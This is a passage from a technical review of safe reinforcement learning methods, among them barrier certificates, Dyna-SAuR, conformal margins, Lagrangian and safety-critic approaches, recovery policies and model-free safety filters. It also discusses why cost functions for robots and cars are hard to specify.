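In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma aimed for zero violations during training. Their agent starts with a user-specified failure set and a safe policy that earns almost no reward, but it has no recorded data or prior knowledge of the dynamics. It learns a dynamics model, a better policy and a barrier certificate together.

A barrier certificate is a barrier function for one fixed policy. It must be non-negative at the starting state and negative at every failure state. Whenever it is non-negative at a state, it must also be non-negative at every next state the model allows under the policy. By induction, the policy never fails, provided the model always allows the true next state.

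The formula for the certificate ensures the first two properties:

$$h(s)=1-\log\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s).$$

Here $f$ is a neural network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in the failure set. Whatever the network computes, $h$ is about $1-\log 2\approx0.31$ at the starting state, and $B$ makes it negative in the failure set. Training can therefore change the sign of the certificate $h$ only at the other states.

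The third property requires adversarial training. An algorithm searches the certified region for states from which $h$ could become most negative, adjusts the network to remove the problem, and searches again. It keeps many candidate states and moves them partly at random because there may be several separate weak points. Finding no weak point does not prove that none exists, and the search space grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

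To explore, the agent samples several noisy versions of its policy's action and executes one whose predicted outcomes all stay in the certified region. If there is none, it follows the certified policy. New data narrow the range of outcomes the model predicts, so more states can be certified. An extra term in the training objective makes the network less likely to lose states that are already certified.

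Luo and Ma report zero violations on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state dimensions. In one task, the agent has to swing a rod as far as possible without letting it reach 90 degrees, so the best behaviour is close to failure. Earlier methods committed hundreds of violations before earning decent rewards, and had at least 80 unsafe runs even on the two-dimensional pendulum. The absence of violations is an experimental result, because the proof assumes a calibrated model. They call obtaining such a model a challenging open question, especially when new data differ from old, and use the ensemble's predictions as a coarse substitute.

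### Dyna-SAuR

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to a simulated walking robot with 17 state dimensions. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, takes a failure set and an initial dataset as inputs and learns a dynamics model, a safety filter and a control policy in turn.

The model is an ensemble of seven networks. For each state and action, the method computes how much entropy, a measure of spread, epistemic uncertainty leaves in the prediction of the next state $\hat S_{t+1}$. The certain set contains the pairs for which this entropy $\mathbb H$ is below a threshold:

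$$\mathcal E=\{(s,a):\ \mathbb H(\hat S_{t+1})\le\lambda_1\}.$$

The filter's training treats leaving the certain set as a failure, just like falling over, so states that the model predicts badly count as unsafe. A robot in a state that the model predicts well may be moving too fast to avoid entering one that the model predicts badly. The filter has to intervene while the robot can still avoid such a state.

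In each state, the filter divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones with a flat boundary, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. DH-RL, an earlier method, learned the boundary's direction $w$ and offset $b$ directly. That makes learning harder, because doubling both leaves the boundary where it was, and many values put it outside the range of possible actions. Dyna-SAuR learns a single vector $u$ of length between 0 and 1, from which it computes

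$$w=\frac{u}{\|u\|_2},\qquad b=(2\|u\|_2-1)\,\|w\|_1,\qquad\text{allowing only actions with } w\cdot a\ge b.$$

The direction of $u$ points to the allowed side, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. Suppose the action is a push on a cart, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Then $u=0.75$ allows only pushes of 0.5 or more, while $u=-0.25$ allows any push up to 0.5. When Eisele and colleagues went back to learning $w$ and $b$ directly, the method failed to learn a reliable filter that still allowed high rewards.

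The filter learns by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the simulated system stays safe and in the certain set. When either condition fails, it receives −100 and the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward for a run of $T$ steps is $100(1-2\times0.99^T)$, which is zero at about 69 steps and 90 at about 298. The value of a state therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. This bound holds only for the simulated system, and only if the learned value is accurate.

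A filter that forbade almost everything could also get a high score, so training penalises long vectors $u$. Half the simulated runs test the filter against the latest control policy with added noise, and the other half against noise alone. Many runs start shortly before an earlier failure, when a correction may still help, or in states with high rewards, where too much caution would reduce the reward most.

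Once the filter stops improving, the control policy trains with it, both inside the model and for 40,000 steps in the environment. The reward falls by the size of each correction, which encourages the policy to propose actions that need no correction. The new data go into the model, and the next round starts with a new filter and a new policy. Training one filter takes about 40 minutes for the cart-pole task and about 7 hours for the walking robot.

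Eisele and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds. In the first task, CartPole, which has a four-dimensional state, a cart carrying a pole has to reach position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8 without tilting the pole by more than about 24 degrees. In the second, Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward while keeping its height and the tilt of its torso within limits. After a bad take-off, the robot can't avoid exceeding the height limit, whatever it does in the air.

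On CartPole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer training failures than each of three baselines: DH-RL, a Lagrangian method, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. On CartPole, it had at most one failure per seed. It earned the highest reward of the three safe methods on CartPole and about the same reward as the Lagrangian method on Walker. The learner with no safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

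The certain set grew a great deal on CartPole but less on Walker, where rewards soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list expanding the set in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation.

They also checked the model's accuracy inside the certain set by comparing the predictions of five successive models from one CartPole run with the true dynamics. The comparison covered two slices of the state space, with 32 actions at each of 6,561 points per slice. Every tested state-action pair in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01, and the region of accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain set, so the threshold was conservative here. But errors of 0.01 could add up to 1 over 100 steps, more than the 0.7 between the goal and the end of the track. The method limits this by ending simulated runs whose accumulated uncertainty is too high. They did not check the model's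 accuracy this way for Walker, which has contact with the ground and many more dimensions.

### Failures in the initial data

The failure counts don't show how the team obtained the initial data. For CartPole, the team collected 30,000 steps with a standard controller it had designed to balance the pole, adding noise to the controller's actions and replacing every second action with a random one. Engineers normally compute such a controller from the equations of motion, so knowledge of the dynamics helped to produce the data even though Dyna-SAuR never used the equations.

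Walker required 4 million steps of data, the same number as in 100 later rounds of learning. The filter needs this much data to establish that the model is accurate across a large part of a six-dimensional action space. To collect it, the team first trained another agent to step forward and keep its balance, then ran a partly trained version of that agent with the same noise and random actions.

Eisele and colleagues collected the data without safety constraints and did not report the number of failures. A walking robot that chose half its actions at random would presumably fall many times in 4 million steps, and training the agent that produced the data probably caused more falls.

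The learner without a safety mechanism received the same dataset, and the two other baselines trained for an equal number of steps before their failures were counted. The hundredfold reduction therefore holds for the phase it covers, but the experiment doesn't show that a robot can learn to walk with few falls from the beginning.

Eisele and colleagues point out that recordings made under any other policy could replace the initial data. That would help where a company already has records of a similar machine. But records of ordinary operation contain few random actions, and random actions gave this dataset its coverage. Still, the loop took the agent well beyond its initial data. On CartPole those data were far from the goal, and on Walker the final policy walked with a gait that the data did not contain.

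### Falling back on a safe policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent decides when to fall back on its safe policy by tracking how much of its cost budget $d$ it has used. Before each action it computes

$$\Phi=\underbrace{\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. The agent acts if $\Phi<d$, and otherwise the safe policy takes over.

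Suppose the budget is 5 knocks, ignoring discounting, and the agent has used 2. If the model predicts 1.5 more knocks and the allowance for its uncertainty is 1, the total is 4.5 and the agent may continue. If the allowance were 2, the total would be 5.5 and the safe policy would take over. The allowance is the sum of an amount added at each predicted step, proportional to how much the models in the ensemble disagree. It replaces a search for the worst plausible model, which would be intractable.

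The agent plans with simulated runs that end as soon as the safe policy would take over. The last reward in each run is a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there, so the agent learns to avoid the handover wherever it can safely earn more. Uncertainty raises an action's estimated cost, but the agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it collects data there when the remaining budget allows it.

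The accompanying theorem states that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the budget and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It assumes a calibrated model, known limits on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics. The safe policy must satisfy the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. From any state, it must also incur no more cost than the best policy, which is a strong requirement. The implemented version uses an ensemble and learns the cost function from observed costs, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

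The team tested the method on five simulated tasks, with five seeds each, in which the safe policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. The method stayed within the budget on every task and earned about as much reward as the other methods that did so, or more. It also stayed within the budget in another test, where the safe policy came from 2 million recorded steps.

The team also trained the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The policy chose 60 actions per second, and the actuators and position measurements had delays. Over five seeds, the reward was roughly double that of the safe policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. This is better evidence than a simulation can provide, because unmodelled delay made the safety filter fail on the full-size truck. However, the budget limits a total cost, so a single run may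 still include a collision. The team leaves constraints on individual states, and learning without resets between episodes, to future work.

### Calibrating the error bars

All these methods need error bars that are wide enough, and none of them can guarantee that an ensemble provides them. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that sets the width from a model's past errors. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors and needs a margin that the next error will exceed at most 2% of the time. It sorts the errors and takes the 98th smallest. If the next error is statistically interchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 2% chance of landing in the last two. In general, with $K$ errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

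$$r=\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

For a miss rate of 2%, this requires at least 49 recorded errors.

The result holds for any model, because a bad model gets a wide margin. But the 2% is an average over situations, so all the misses could occur at the edge of a table. The assumption that errors are interchangeable also fails whenever a learning robot enters a new region or refits its model.

Adaptive conformal prediction responds by adjusting the rate it uses after every step:

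$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\delta(\alpha-e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_k$, which widens the margin. With a target of 2%, it takes 49 steps without a miss to undo the effect of one miss. This keeps the long-run miss rate near the target, but the margin widens only after an error has exceeded it.

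*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* combines this technique with a barrier function. The designer supplies rough equations of motion, and the algorithm learns the remainder as a weighted sum of waves with random frequencies. The action enters the learned part linearly, so the filter's optimisation problem remains easy to solve. Solving it took about 0.4 milliseconds in the tests, roughly seven times faster than with a version without this structure. The algorithm then compares the predicted and actual values of the barrier condition to compute the conformal margin, and requires the condition to hold by at least that margin.

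The team simulated 100 training runs on each of two systems. It gave the algorithm a cart-pole model in which the cart was 50% too heavy, and a quadrotor model with the wrong mass and no wind. A run counted as safe only if the system stayed in the safe set throughout every training episode.

| Share of runs that stayed safe | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, no safety constraint (an earlier method) | 0% | 0% |
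| Barrier function, no margin for error | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier function with conformal margin | 100% | 98% |

The margin clearly reduced failures. In many of the failures without it, the barrier function fell only slightly below zero, so a modest margin was enough to prevent them. With 100 runs, the full method's true failure rates could still be about 3% for the cart-pole and 7% for the quadrotor.

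The theorem is weaker than the table suggests. It limits the probability of violating the barrier condition to 2% per step. At that limit, a run of 100 steps would have an 87% chance of at least one violation if violations were independent. A violation need not cause a failure, because the condition is stricter than staying in the safe set. The theorem also doesn't show that the motors can always produce an action that satisfies the condition. The margin does not depend on the state, so it does not widen in advance when the robot enters unfamiliar territory. The paper leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

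### What each method still has to be given

Every method here takes the definition of danger from a person, and they differ mainly in what they start from.

| Method | Definition of danger | Starting point | Assumption behind the safety claim | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Failure set | Data from a random policy | Calibrated model; unavoidable failures happen within a known horizon | Fewer than with model-free methods |
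| Luo and Ma | Failure set and a hand-written function based on it | Safe policy with almost no reward | Calibrated model | None, with 2 to 4 state dimensions |
| Eisele and colleagues | Failure set | 30,000 or 4 million recorded steps | Model accurate throughout the certain set | At least 100 times fewer than the baselines, leaving out the initial data |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Cost and budget | Safe policy from a simulator or recorded data | Calibrated model; known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change | Total cost within budget in all reported tests |
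| *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Barrier function | Rough equations of motion | Past errors are a guide to the next one | In 0 of 100 and 2 of 100 runs |

A designer who has a rough simulator, a safe policy or recorded data can often obtain the other two without an accident. The simulator can produce a safe policy, the policy can collect data, and the data can yield either a model or another safe policy. For a new kind of machine with none of these, someone has to produce the first one, and doing so by trial and error on the machine itself would cause the accidents the designer wants to avoid.

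## Can a method do without a dynamics model?

A model-free method records what followed each action and uses those records to improve the policy or estimate danger, without predicting the next state. This avoids the compounding errors of a learned model, but the agent still needs somewhere to gain that experience. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) compares five such methods and aims only for a safe final policy. It notes that avoiding every violation during training is closer to control theory and relies on a known dynamics model or a carefully designed safety function.

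### The Lagrangian method

After each round of training, the Lagrangian method updates the weight $\lambda$ of its cost penalty:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\},$$

where $J_c$ is the measured cost, $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose a robot arm may knock a glass 25 times per run on average, currently knocks it 75 times, and starts with $\lambda=0$ and $\eta=0.01$. Each update then adds 0.5 to $\lambda$. If the policy begins to change only when $\lambda$ reaches 2, the arm goes through four rounds at 75 knocks per run before anything improves.

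The weight $\lambda$ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget of 25, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to that level. The policy then becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ slowly falls, and the knocks can return. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this lag and the resulting oscillation as a well-known weakness of such methods.

In tests of 12 algorithms on nine simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25, a standard Lagrangian method's average cost over the last 100 rounds of training exceeded the budget on four tasks. On three of these the excess was within the margin of error, but on the fourth, which used a swimming robot, the average cost was 30.5.

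Their own algorithm, CSPO, adds a second penalty that applies only while the cost exceeds the budget. With $g$ as the excess and $\nabla g$ as its sensitivity to changes in the policy's parameters, the total penalty weight is roughly

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,g\}}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where the designer chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, which reduces overshooting. CSPO's average cost was within the budget on all nine tasks. But when it did exceed the budget during training, it took about two to seven rounds to recover on the three tasks for which Belouadah and colleagues analysed this by sensitivity. They also warn that estimates of $\nabla g$ may be noisy when costs are sparse, and collisions are usually rare events.

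CSPO shortens the delay, but like every Lagrangian method, it responds to costs the agent has already incurred. This limitation probably helps explain why Dyna-SAuR had far fewer training failures than its Lagrangian baseline.

### Safety critics

A safety critic estimates the danger of each action before the agent takes it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the equation

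$$Q(s,a)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. A failure scores 1. An action that is certain to cause failure in $k$ steps scores $\gamma^k$, and if the failure has only probability $p$, the score is $p\gamma^k$.

The critic learns these scores from recorded transitions. The first time the arm drops a glass, the critic learns a high score for the state in which the glass is falling. The next time the arm reaches a similar state, the action that led there gets a higher score too. Over many runs, the higher scores spread back to earlier actions, although the critic never predicts a next state.

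During a run, the agent may choose only actions that score at or below a threshold. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the threshold is 0.1. An action that makes failure certain in 21 steps scores $0.9^{21}\approx 0.109$ and is forbidden, but one that makes failure certain in 22 steps scores $0.9^{22}\approx 0.098$ and is allowed. A designer who chooses 0.1 as an acceptable risk therefore also chooses a warning time of 21 steps, perhaps without realising it.

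Whether 21 steps is enough depends on the dynamics. Suppose the critic for the car that can brake at 8 m/s² has learned perfectly what happens if the car brakes fully from now on. There are ten steps per second. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop, but the score reaches the threshold only about 24.4 metres from the wall, so the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s. At 30 m/s it needs 56 metres, but the score reaches the threshold at about 45 metres, so the car hits the wall at 13 m/s.

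Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 extends the warning time to 229 steps but makes learning harder, because each score then depends on events much further in the future. Keeping $\gamma=0.9$ and lowering the threshold would not work well, because a failure 100 steps away scores about 0.00003, which a neural network is unlikely to distinguish from zero.

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation for critics that estimate total discounted cost. If the estimate is accurate and never exceeds $\varepsilon\gamma^T$, the expected cost of each step stays within $\varepsilon$ over a span of $T$ steps. They use a threshold of 0.1 on all six of their tasks and equate this threshold with a span of at least 100 steps. They argue that a long span need not make the agent too cautious. For example, if a racing car can avoid an obstacle from 20 steps away, looking further ahead does not change its best actions.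 This is right if the critic is accurate, but someone has to know that 20 steps are enough, and whether they are depends on how the car brakes and steers.

The score also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would happen. A 12% chance of failure on the next step scores 0.108, which is above the threshold, while certain failure in 22 steps scores below it.

### Where the failures come from

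A critic trained on data without failures has no basis for giving any action a high risk score. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pre-train the agent in an environment where failures are tolerable. They suggest a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a setting with a person present, or records of past accidents. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task and tries varied actions, including unsafe ones. It then learns a new task while the critic constrains its actions.

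The pre-training data matters because an action's score depends on what the agent does afterwards. Data from an early, random policy would make even a careful action look dangerous, since reckless actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on runs in which the policy already obeys the critic's current threshold.

The experiments simulated navigation, a four-legged walking robot, and a five-fingered hand that manipulates objects. While learning the new task, the agent reportedly had substantially fewer failures, such as falls and drops, than with standard methods and earlier safe-learning approaches. This comparison covers only the second phase and excludes the agent's failures in the first.

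The critic's equation averages over next states in the pre-training environment. If the robot practised on a dry floor and then works on a wet one, the critic's scores are still based on the dry floor. Practice in a simulator has the same weakness, because a simulator is itself a dynamics model.

Estimating the probability of a rare failure also takes many attempts. An agent needs to observe roughly ten failures to estimate the probability to within about a third of its value, which takes about 10,000 attempts if the probability is 1 in 1,000. A neural network can reduce this number by sharing evidence between similar situations, but only if those situations are about equally dangerous.

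### The discounted safety equation

A label of 0 or 1 does not show how close the agent came to failing. A margin function $l(s)$ does, so an agent can learn something from a near miss. The discounted safety equation is a version of the reachability equation that reinforcement learning can solve from observed transitions:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,l(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. In practice the algorithm estimates a separate value for each action and uses the next state it observed, so it never needs the function $f$.

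Without the discount, a learning algorithm that starts from a poor guess can settle on a false solution to the equation. With the discount, each update multiplies the largest error in the estimate by at most $\gamma < 1$. The discounted equation therefore has only one solution, and the algorithm converges to it from any starting guess in the ideal case where it keeps updating every state.

The discount also makes the result too optimistic. Suppose the car is 24 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, one metre too close to stop. Exact reachability gives this state a value of −1. To find the discounted value, start at the end of the full-braking run and work backwards in half-second steps:

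| Distance from wall (m) | $V$ with $\gamma=0.9$ | $V$ with $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −0.95 |
| 8 | 0.34 | −0.86 |
| 15 | 1.81 | −0.70 |
| 24 | 4.03 | −0.45 |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the value at 24 metres is positive, so a filter would treat the state as safe although a crash is unavoidable. The value reaches zero only when the car is about 20 metres away, and braking from there leads to a crash at 9 m/s. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value reaches zero at about 24.5 metres and the crash speed is 3 m/s. The error always makes the state look safer than it is, because the equation gives some weight to the current margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin to come. Training can start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it towards 1, though this slows learning.

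This approach scales much better than a grid, which is why Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to estimate $V$ for their simulated robot.

The agent still has to get data from beyond the boundary. If the car has always stopped at least 5 metres short of the wall, every recorded margin is 5 or more, and the equation cannot produce a negative value from them. A designer could place an imaginary wall in front of the real one and let the car practise crossing it. But the gap between the walls must be wide enough for the worst overshoot during training, so the designer needs a limit on speed and a rough idea of how well the car brakes.

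### Recovery policies

Blocking a dangerous action leaves open what the agent should do instead. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and co-workers published in 2021, trains two policies. A task policy seeks reward and a recovery policy seeks safety, and the critic decides which one acts:

$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\pi_{\text{task}}(s))\le\delta,\\ \pi_{\text{recovery}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

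The split lets the task policy learn with an ordinary algorithm. It also makes the warning time more important, because even a perfect recovery policy can't help if the score reaches $\delta$ only after failure is unavoidable.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that recovery policies tend to be too cautious, and that the task and recovery policies can work against each other. An arm might repeatedly move a glass towards a shelf under the task policy and away from it under the recovery policy, staying near the boundary of the safe region without finishing the task.

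Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Unrolling Safety Layer, corrects a proposed action if the critic's score is too high. It moves the action a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats this up to 20 times. The policy also trains with a penalty for high scores, so its proposals usually need little correction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections do not always converge to a good action. Because the corrections follow the critic's slope, an inaccurate critic can also move the action in the wrong direction.

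### Underestimated costs

Learned cost estimates tend to be too low, so unsafe actions can appear safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) identifies this as a key cause of constraint violations during training.

When a policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm looks for actions with lower estimated cost, and the lowest estimates are often the ones that are furthest below the true cost. Suppose ten actions would each lead to a true future cost of 20, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 17 on average. The algorithm uses this estimate to update the estimated cost of earlier actions, so they can be underestimated too. A planner that picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance has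 the same bias.

To check the diagnosis, Gao and colleagues trained agents with two established constrained algorithms and compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 runs of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low in several environments.

The proposed remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent nears one of these states, MICE adds an extra cost, which increases with the current state's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in memory. The weight of this extra cost increases when the critic's estimates are too low, decreases when they are too high, and fades during training.

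Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six random seeds and 10 million steps each. MICE violated the budget much less than the baselines did and usually earned a similar or higher reward. Its cost estimates were close to the true values. The common remedy of training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

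The zero constraint violations reported for the running tasks mean that the cost of each run, which lasted up to 1,000 steps, stayed below a budget of 25 throughout training. If each unsafe step costs 1, a run with 24 unsafe steps still counts as having no violations.

The cause of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. The extra cost also makes the budget stricter, which could reduce violations even if underestimation were harmless. Gao and colleagues tested this in part by replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A stricter budget alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, and it probably matters that MICE adds the cost near known danger.

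The memory, however, consists of dangerous states the agent has already visited. Gao and colleagues note that collecting such states is prohibitively expensive in areas like autonomous driving and suggest building the memory from existing recordings.

### Filters without equations

Some filters aim for zero violations without using written dynamics equations. One is the simulator-based filter in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian method and another constrained algorithm, both of which had violations even with a budget of zero.

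The queries account for 98% of the filter's computing time. Searching for a safe action in three directions took less than a third as long as searching in ten, but the robot earned only 74% as much reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with a faster learned model, but the filter would then have to account for that model's errors.

The filter also needs a safety index, which plays the part of a barrier function with the sign reversed, so that negative values are safe. For a robot at distance $D$ from an obstacle, the simplest version of their formula is

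$$\phi=\sigma+D_{\min}-D-k\dot D,$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the minimum permitted distance, $\dot D$ is the rate at which the distance changes, and $\sigma$ is an extra margin. The constant $k$ has to be at least the top speed divided by the maximum braking. For the car, with a top speed of 20 m/s and braking of 8 m/s², $k$ must be at least 2.5 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it must be at least 4. With too small a $k$, there may be states in which no action satisfies the filter's condition, however many times it queries the simulator.

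The design rule covers only collision avoidance on a flat surface. It also assumes very short time steps and no more than one obstacle that requires a response at any moment. A filter with a similar name depends on much less prior knowledge to run, but not to prove that it is safe. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predictive filter for a linear system

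$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k.$$

At each step, such a filter finds the best plan $y$ by solving a quadratic program whose safety limits all take the form $Hy+b(x)\ge0$. Engineers normally compute $H$ and $b$ from the matrices $A$ and $B$, but Yin and colleagues learn $H$ and $b$ by reinforcement learning. The filter receives a penalty when the system breaks a limit or when the filter changes an action by a large amount, and a reward when it leaves an action almost unchanged. It also receives a reward for every step the run continues and a penalty if a serious violation ends the run early. Without these two terms, it might learn to end runs quickly to avoid later penalties.

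The filter was tested on simulated systems, including a cart that balances a pole, with a controller disturbed by noise. At the strongest noise level in the balancing task, the unfiltered system broke a limit on 85% of steps. An ordinary neural-network filter reduced this to 9.56%, and the new filter had no violations in 100 episodes. It also needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than a conventional predictive filter.

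The conventional filter failed at this noise level because its solver could not find a permitted plan. But the filter used a linear approximation of the cart-pole's nonlinear motion, so the test partly measured the effect of an inaccurate model. At low noise, the filter kept the system safe and changed the controller's actions far less than the learned filter did.

"Verifiable" refers to a theorem for checking the filter after training. The check looks for the worst combination of starting state and proposed action in a chosen set of states, and asks whether the next state could leave the set. If it can't, the system stays in the set forever. The certificate has several requirements:

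- The dynamics must be linear, and the engineer must know $A$ and $B$, because the check computes the next state as $Ax+Bu$.
- The set must be a polyhedron, a region with flat faces.
- The filter must solve its quadratic program exactly, whereas Yin and colleagues found that about ten solver iterations were enough for good performance in practice.
- The worst-case margin must be zero or more. Because finding it exactly is hard, they propose computing a lower bound, and the certificate holds only if that bound is not negative.

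Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for any of their filters. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the cart-pole, whose simulated motion is nonlinear. They leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real machines to future work. For now, an engineer who knows $A$ and $B$ well enough to certify the filter could use them to compute a conventional filter instead. Learning the filter may be worthwhile for its speed, but the guarantee still requires the dynamics model.

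### When the dynamics change

If rain limits a car's braking to 5 m/s², an engineer who knows this can change one number in a model-based filter and recompute the unsafe set without any crashes. A critic has no separate braking parameter to change, because its scores combine the car's motion with the definition of failure, the policy and the discount. It has to learn new scores from wet-road experience that includes failures or near-failures.

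A critic does better than a dynamics model when the engineer doesn't know what to change in the model. If Alan and colleagues had trained a critic on their truck's runs, it would have learned from the late braking that their model left out, provided its inputs included recent commands. The same applies to slipping fingers and folding towels.

Model-free methods remove the need for a written dynamics model when a machine can fail often without serious damage. A robot that drops a plastic cup a thousand times can learn how cups slip without anyone measuring friction. For a truck, the failures have to come from accident records or a simulator, and this data must match the real truck's behavior closely enough for the critic's scores to be right. Someone also has to choose a discount factor and a threshold that leave the truck enough time to stop.

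## Why are risk functions hard to write by hand?

Someone has to label the failures for a safety critic or specify the limit that a barrier function enforces. In defining danger, the designer makes five choices: which events have a cost, how large each cost is, how early the cost begins, how much total cost the budget allows, and how much weight rare disasters get. Each choice can be wrong even if the dynamics model is exact.

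### Which events have a cost

Distance to the nearest obstacle is a natural first choice, because sensors measure it directly and it falls gradually before a collision. But a robot carrying tea can spill it in the middle of an empty room. When a mug accelerates steadily at a rate $a$, the surface of the tea settles at a slope of $a/g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². In a mug of radius $R$, the tea rises by $Ra/g$ at one side. If $m$ is the gap between the tea and the rim, a margin function for spilling is

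$$l=m-\frac{Ra}{g}.$$

With a radius of 4 centimetres, the tea spills at about 2.5 m/s² if the gap is 1 centimetre and at about 4.9 m/s² if the gap is 2 centimetres. The formula doesn't include the distance to an obstacle, and it leaves out sloshing, which makes the tea rise further. A robot that can't see into the mug also doesn't know $m$.

Distance doesn't measure the risk of toppling either. Pushing a vase near its base slides it along the table, while the same push near the rim tips it over, but the distance between finger and vase is zero in both cases. A strict distance limit would also forbid the task, since the robot has to touch the mug and put it down on something.

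Some harms are hard to measure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) give the example of uncomfortable manoeuvres by a self-driving car, which people judge differently. They add that writing constraints that reflect every safety requirement is too expensive to be practical, even with dedicated engineering.

### Yes-or-no costs and graded costs

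Suppose a robot learns from a penalty of 1 when a mug falls off the table and 0 otherwise. Putting the mug down 1 millimetre from the edge gets the same penalty as putting it in the middle, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to avoid the edge until a mug has fallen.

A graded cost begins earlier, for example 10 centimetres from the edge, and increases as the mug gets closer. This gives the agent a warning, but the designer now has to choose where the cost begins and how steeply it rises, and a poor choice can reward the wrong behaviour. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns driving through intersections, includes a baseline with a graded penalty of this kind. At every step the car loses

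$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d>0.5,\\ 1-d & \text{if } 0.2<d\le0.5,\\ 3(1-d) & \text{if } d\le0.2,\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is its distance from another vehicle. A collision costs 50. At a distance of 0.1, the car loses 2.7 per step, so after 19 steps it has lost more than a collision would have cost. If a collision also ends the run, then on these two terms alone, hitting the other vehicle can score better than waiting beside it.

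*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes a similar problem with a robot that bounces a ball on a racket. Its reward depends on how close the ball is to the desired peak height, so the robot may lift the racket with the ball resting on it.

One established remedy is to pay the agent for changes in a quantity. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance from the table edge up to some limit, and adds

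$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, moving 5 centimetres towards the edge loses exactly what moving 5 centimetres back regains, so the agent can't collect reward by going back and forth. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever a run can end, the extra reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It can help the agent learn sooner, but the original cost still has to define the harm correctly.

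For driving, a common graded measure is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. At a distance of 20 metres, it is 1 second if the car is approaching at 20 m/s and 20 seconds if it is approaching at 1 m/s. Distance alone would not distinguish these situations. But if time to collision is calculated only for obstacles in the car's path, it is infinite for a car that overtakes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare.

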